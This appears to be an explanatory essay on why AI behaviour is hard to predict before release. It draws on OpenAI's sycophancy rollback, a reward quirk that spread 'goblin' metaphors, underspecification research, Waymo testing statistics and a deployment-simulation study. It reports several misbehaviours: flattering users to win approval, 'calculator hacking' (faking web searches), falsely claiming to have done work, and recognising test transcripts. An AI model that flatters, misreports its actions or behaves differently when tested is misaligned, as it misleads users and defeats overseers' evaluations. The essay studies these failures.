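OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning, using several reward signals to score each answer. An update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

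A small change in weights can be enough. The scores below are invented.

| Answer | Main signal | Users' approval | Total at 80/20 | Total at 60/40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

Training favours the candid answer when users' approval counts for a fifth of the total (an 80/20 split), but favours the flattering one once approval counts for more than a third. A thumbs-down is still useful in many conversations because it often means that something has gone wrong, but users may well press the thumbs-up when they are told that a rash plan is brilliant.

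OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not report testing it directly by retraining the model without the signal. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tried it separately. The update also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations, which OpenAI said had made sycophancy worse in some cases.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said before the release that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not specifically report sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. Its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, so the company released it. It later said this was the wrong decision.

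The trial with users was a poor check on this fault because it relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback that OpenAI had added to training. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would also do well in the trial.

OpenAI had noticed a problem by Sunday 27 April. That night it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. It promised to test for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when user trials look good.

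### Goblins

A year later OpenAI explained why its models had started to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors, a much less harmful habit. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. The company was not alarmed until its next models mentioned the creatures more often.

ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which had instructions to be playful and enthusiastic. It produced 2.5 per cent of all responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of goblins. That is nearly 80 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

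OpenAI had trained this personality with a reward signal meant to encourage its style. When its researchers compared answers to the same problems, they found that in 76.2 per cent of the data sets the signal tended to score answers higher if they contained "goblin" or "gremlin". OpenAI had wanted to encourage playfulness, but the signal was apparently rewarding one outward sign of it, the mention of creatures.

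The reward applied only to the Nerdy personality, so it did not immediately explain the mentions of goblins elsewhere. During training, however, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions. For instance, if they tripled from 3 to 9 in 100 answers with the instructions, they might triple from 3 to 9 in 10,000 without them. OpenAI also reused some of the models' answers as examples for later training. In the examples for GPT-5.5, it found many mentions of goblins and gremlins and too many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

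The evidence about the reward is direct. The explanation for how the habit spread is plausible but less certain, because OpenAI inferred it from the parallel rise and did not report training a comparison model without the Nerdy reward.

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. By then it had started training GPT-5.5, which never had a Nerdy setting but mentioned goblins even more often than its predecessor. Employees noticed the goblins as soon as they tried the model in Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, and the company added an instruction not to mention them.

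## How much of a system's behaviour can be known before release?

OpenAI's tests looked good before it released the version of GPT-4o that flattered its users. Developers can learn a lot about a system before release, including roughly how often it will make common mistakes. But two systems with the same test score may behave differently in situations the test didn't cover, and a failure that happens once in ten million uses will probably not appear in a million trials.

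### Fifty models with the same test score

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) uses a simple epidemic model to show how different parameter values can fit the same data. In the model, each infected person stays infectious for D days. Early in the outbreak, each one passes the disease to β people a day, so the number of infected people grows at a rate of β − 1/D a day. Case counts from those weeks are enough to estimate this difference, but not β or D separately. The values below are invented.

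| β | D | Early growth rate per day | Share of the population infected at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 days | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 | about 30% |
| 0.7 | 2 days | 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 | about 5% |

A program that fits the early counts could return either row, depending on its starting values, and more counts from the same weeks would not help. Epidemiologists solve this problem with outside knowledge, such as how long patients stay infectious.

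A neural network has millions of parameters, so its training data usually leave far more undecided. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier on the same pictures, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting parameters. They also took a larger, partly trained model and repeated the last stage of its training 30 times. The table gives the average percentage of pictures the copies classified correctly, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

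| Pictures | 50 copies of the smaller model | 30 copies of the larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Very low contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |

The copies scored almost the same on ordinary pictures. The scores of the smaller model's copies varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated pictures, and a copy's score on ordinary pictures did not predict its score on altered ones. The larger model did much better overall, but its copies still differed.

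The second experiment used BERT, a language model. The researchers trained it from scratch five times, then trained each version further, 20 times with different random seeds, to rate how similar two sentences are. All 100 models' ratings correlated about equally well with people's, between 0.87 and 0.90. The researchers then measured how much closer each model rated "a doctor is walking" to "a woman is walking" than to "a man is walking", and did the same for other occupations. The correlation between this difference and the actual share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the models. Some models therefore relied on gender much more than others, and a company that looked only at the test scores could have released either kind.

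Pixelation lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 56 percentage points on average, far more than the copies differed from one another. Most of the damage was therefore common to all 50 copies, and the results do not show that random seeds cause most failures. In the paper's experiment on classifying skin conditions, chance could explain most of the extra variation between models on particular skin types. Later work on AlphaZero supports the basic finding that repeated training runs can lead to different behaviour, since four runs split evenly between two replies to the same chess opening.

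### What a clean test can prove

If a system fails with probability p in each trial, its chance of passing n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 per cent gives the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

A system that passes all 300 trials in a test could still fail once in 100 uses. If its failure rate were any higher, the test would have produced at least one failure more than 95 per cent of the time.

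*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Driverless cars would have to cover about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that their rate is no higher. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to do this. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Measuring the rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same fleet. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough to show that the injury rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

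A large fleet covers the distance much faster. Waymo reports that its cars had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, including about 50 million in the previous three months. But it still publishes no separate result for fatal crashes, because it considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant one. The total also combines every version of its software. At 50 million miles a quarter, one version would need more than 16 months to reach 275 million, and Waymo changes its software more often than that. Miles driven on earlier versions are still some evidence about the current one if little has changed, but a single release in August 2025 introduced the school-bus fault. A company also gathers driverless miles like these only after release.

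Simulation can reduce the driving needed to test software in dangerous situations. If a situation comes up once in a million miles, cars would have to drive 3 billion miles to meet it 3,000 times, whereas a simulator can create it 3,000 times. If the software passes every time, its failure rate in that situation is probably below one in 1,000, which adds less than one failure per billion miles. This works only if the simulator is realistic and somebody has thought of the situation. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced each driver in turn with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. But people had caused all these crashes, so the exercise could not reveal fatal mistakes that only a computer would make.

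Staged release limits the harm from faults that testing missed, but it also delays their discovery. Suppose a fault occurs once in 100,000 trips and a company provides 500,000 trips a week. If every trip used the new software, the fault would occur about five times in the first week. If only 1 per cent of trips used it, the fault would take 20 weeks on average to occur once.

The limits on a staged release can also fail. In October 2025, when only some Waymos were allowed to use freeways, a routing error sent one that wasn't allowed onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in the right-hand lane. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reports that an SUV driver trying to get round it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet.

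Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, suggest that small risks in the short term may lead to larger gains later if automated vehicles improve with experience. The safety engineer Phil Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, objects that net failure rates are only part of safety. He thinks people will also care whether the cars shift risk onto someone else or drive negligently.

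### The same software makes the same mistake

The 3/n rule assumes that each trial is a separate chance to fail. Suppose a company completes 1,000 test trips without a failure, but they are the same 50 trips repeated 20 times in the same conditions. If the software reacts in much the same way each time, the 1,000 trips count as only about 50 trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 6 per cent instead of 0.3 per cent.

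Shared software also makes failures happen together, as when seven Waymos drove into closed lanes on one day, so a clean record can be very misleading. Two fleets could each average one crash per million trips, with crashes in the first happening one at a time. The second could have no crashes until a combination of weather and roadworks that occurs once in a billion trips causes 1,000 in a day.

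| | Separate crashes | Crashes all on one day |
|---|---|---|
| Average crashes per million trips | 1 | 1 |
| Crashes expected in 100 million test trips | 100 | 100 |
| Chance of seeing none | practically zero | about 90% |

If testers of the second fleet see no crashes and apply the rule, they will conclude that it has at most 0.03 crashes per million trips, about 1/33 of the true rate. To correct this kind of error, testers need to drive in more varied conditions, because driving more miles in the same season and city does little to help.

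### How well did OpenAI's forecasts hold up?

The best recent evidence on whether tests predict behaviour in use comes from an OpenAI study, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took real conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details and had a new model write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about using a tool. After release, the researchers ran the same checks on real conversations with the new model. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

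They compared this method with OpenAI's usual test, which uses conversations that had provoked bad behaviour before. Such conversations may be good for finding faults, but they are a poor sample of what people ask. For kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half, the new method correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 92 per cent of the time. The usual test was right 54 per cent of the time, little better than chance.

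The method was much less impressive when compared with assuming that rates of misbehaviour would stay the same. For GPT-5.4, it gave the better forecast for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and its average score was no better. It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate changed by at least half, but a developer can't know in advance which cases those will be.

The method's largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for information. OpenAI's researchers forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated software environment and the real one. If the simulation had matched the real environment perfectly, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.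 The researchers were assessing their own company's method, but they registered their hypotheses in advance and published results that went against them.

Real conversations are also less likely to look like tests to a model. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to identify tests from transcripts, it recognised at least 98.9 per cent of those from traditional tests and mistook 5.4 per cent of real conversations for tests. A model that can recognise a test may behave better in it, though recognition alone doesn't prove that it does. In simulated conversations, signs that the model had recognised a test were nearly as rare as in real use.

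A test of a million simulated conversations has only about a one-in-ten chance of including a failure that happens once in ten million conversations. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to get past this limit by estimating how likely each test query is to produce a particular bad behaviour, which someone must specify in advance. A few queries are much riskier than the rest, and the highest risk found grows predictably as the number of queries increases. The researchers could therefore forecast risks for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested.

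### Other ways to look ahead

Developers can also search for failures on purpose, examine a network's internals or reason from its training objective. Each of these misses different things.

| Method | What it can catch | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling ordinary use | Common failures and their approximate frequency | Very rare failures and new kinds of use |
| Deliberate search | Failures that ordinary use would almost never reveal | How often they will happen |
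| Examining internals | Which of several known rules a model has learned | Rules nobody thought to look for |
| Reasoning from the objective | Ways to score well that defeat the purpose | Which of them training will find |

The ring attack on KataGo is the clearest success for deliberate search, because millions of ordinary games had not corrected the weakness. Searching is harder when developers want typical examples of a rare failure, which would show them how it is likely to happen in use. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods for finding such examples in language models, for behaviours such as swearing or switching languages. None of the earlier training methods it tested beat simply drawing replies until enough of them show the behaviour, then training the model on those. Developers need more help as the behaviour gets rarer, but this approach also becomes less practical.

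Examining a model's internal workings can sometimes reveal differences that test scores miss. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) reports experiments on two small tasks, including judging whether a string of brackets is balanced. A model that only counts brackets would accept ")(" because it has one of each kind, while a model that has learned how brackets nest would reject it. If the training examples never include such a string, both models can score perfectly. The researchers found that certain attention patterns, which show what information a network combines, predicted which models would follow the nesting rule on new examples.

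The patterns were useful for prediction even when direct experiments suggested that they suppressed this behaviour. They were like a fever, which a doctor can use to predict the course of an illness without thinking that it causes the illness. But the researchers found the link by comparing many models whose behaviour they could check. A company with one large new model has no such collection, and it may not know which two rules to compare.

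Predicting a system's behaviour from its objective takes almost no effort and can work very well. Anyone who had counted the points available in the boat-racing game could have seen that circling might score well. But all 100 of D'Amour and colleagues' sentence-rating models had the same objective, so nobody could have used it to tell which would rely heavily on gender. Similarly, people could predict from AlphaZero's objective that it would win, but not which moves it would play.

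### Were the surprises really unforeseeable?

Arthur Samuel complained that people blame the computer for human failings. The makers of a system have an obvious reason to do this, since calling a failure a surprise makes it sound like bad luck. Many of the failures in feeds, chatbots and games followed a well-known pattern in which the system found an easy way to raise a score. On this view, people who choose a proxy and reward a powerful system for raising it should expect trouble and have no excuse when it occurs.

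Makers can reply that they may foresee a kind of failure but not a particular case, just as a shipping company knows that some of its ships will meet storms but not which ships or when. A general warning that a model may cheat doesn't tell an engineer which line of code to change. Published warnings can also make failures look easier to foresee than they were. If employees raise 200 concerns before a release and three come true, journalists will probably hear only about those three.

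An employee warned in 2017 that Facebook's emoji weights could lead to more spam, abuse and clickbait, but did not mention that posts with many angry faces would be especially likely to contain misinformation. The warning was still specific enough to test. Facebook could have ranked some users' feeds with the new weights and others with the old ones, then compared how much abuse and clickbait each group saw. Facebook could not have known every consequence in advance, but that does not excuse taking until 2020 to cut the angry reaction's weight to zero.

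The makers' reply is more convincing for calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues describe it as a new form of reward hacking and mention no earlier warning, though companies don't publish every internal concern. Researchers had known for years that models might pretend to have done work. But someone could have predicted that a chatbot would falsely claim to have read a document or run a test without predicting that it would use a web browser to do sums.

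OpenAI could nevertheless have discovered calculator hacking without predicting it. Williams and colleagues later ran an automated check on simulated GPT-5.1 conversations, which detected the behaviour, and they concluded that the check would have done so before release. They caution that this is one fairly common behaviour, so the result is weak evidence of how many rarer ones the check would miss. The result still weakens the excuse that nobody could have known, because the check needed only conversations with an earlier model and someone to look at the new model's replies.
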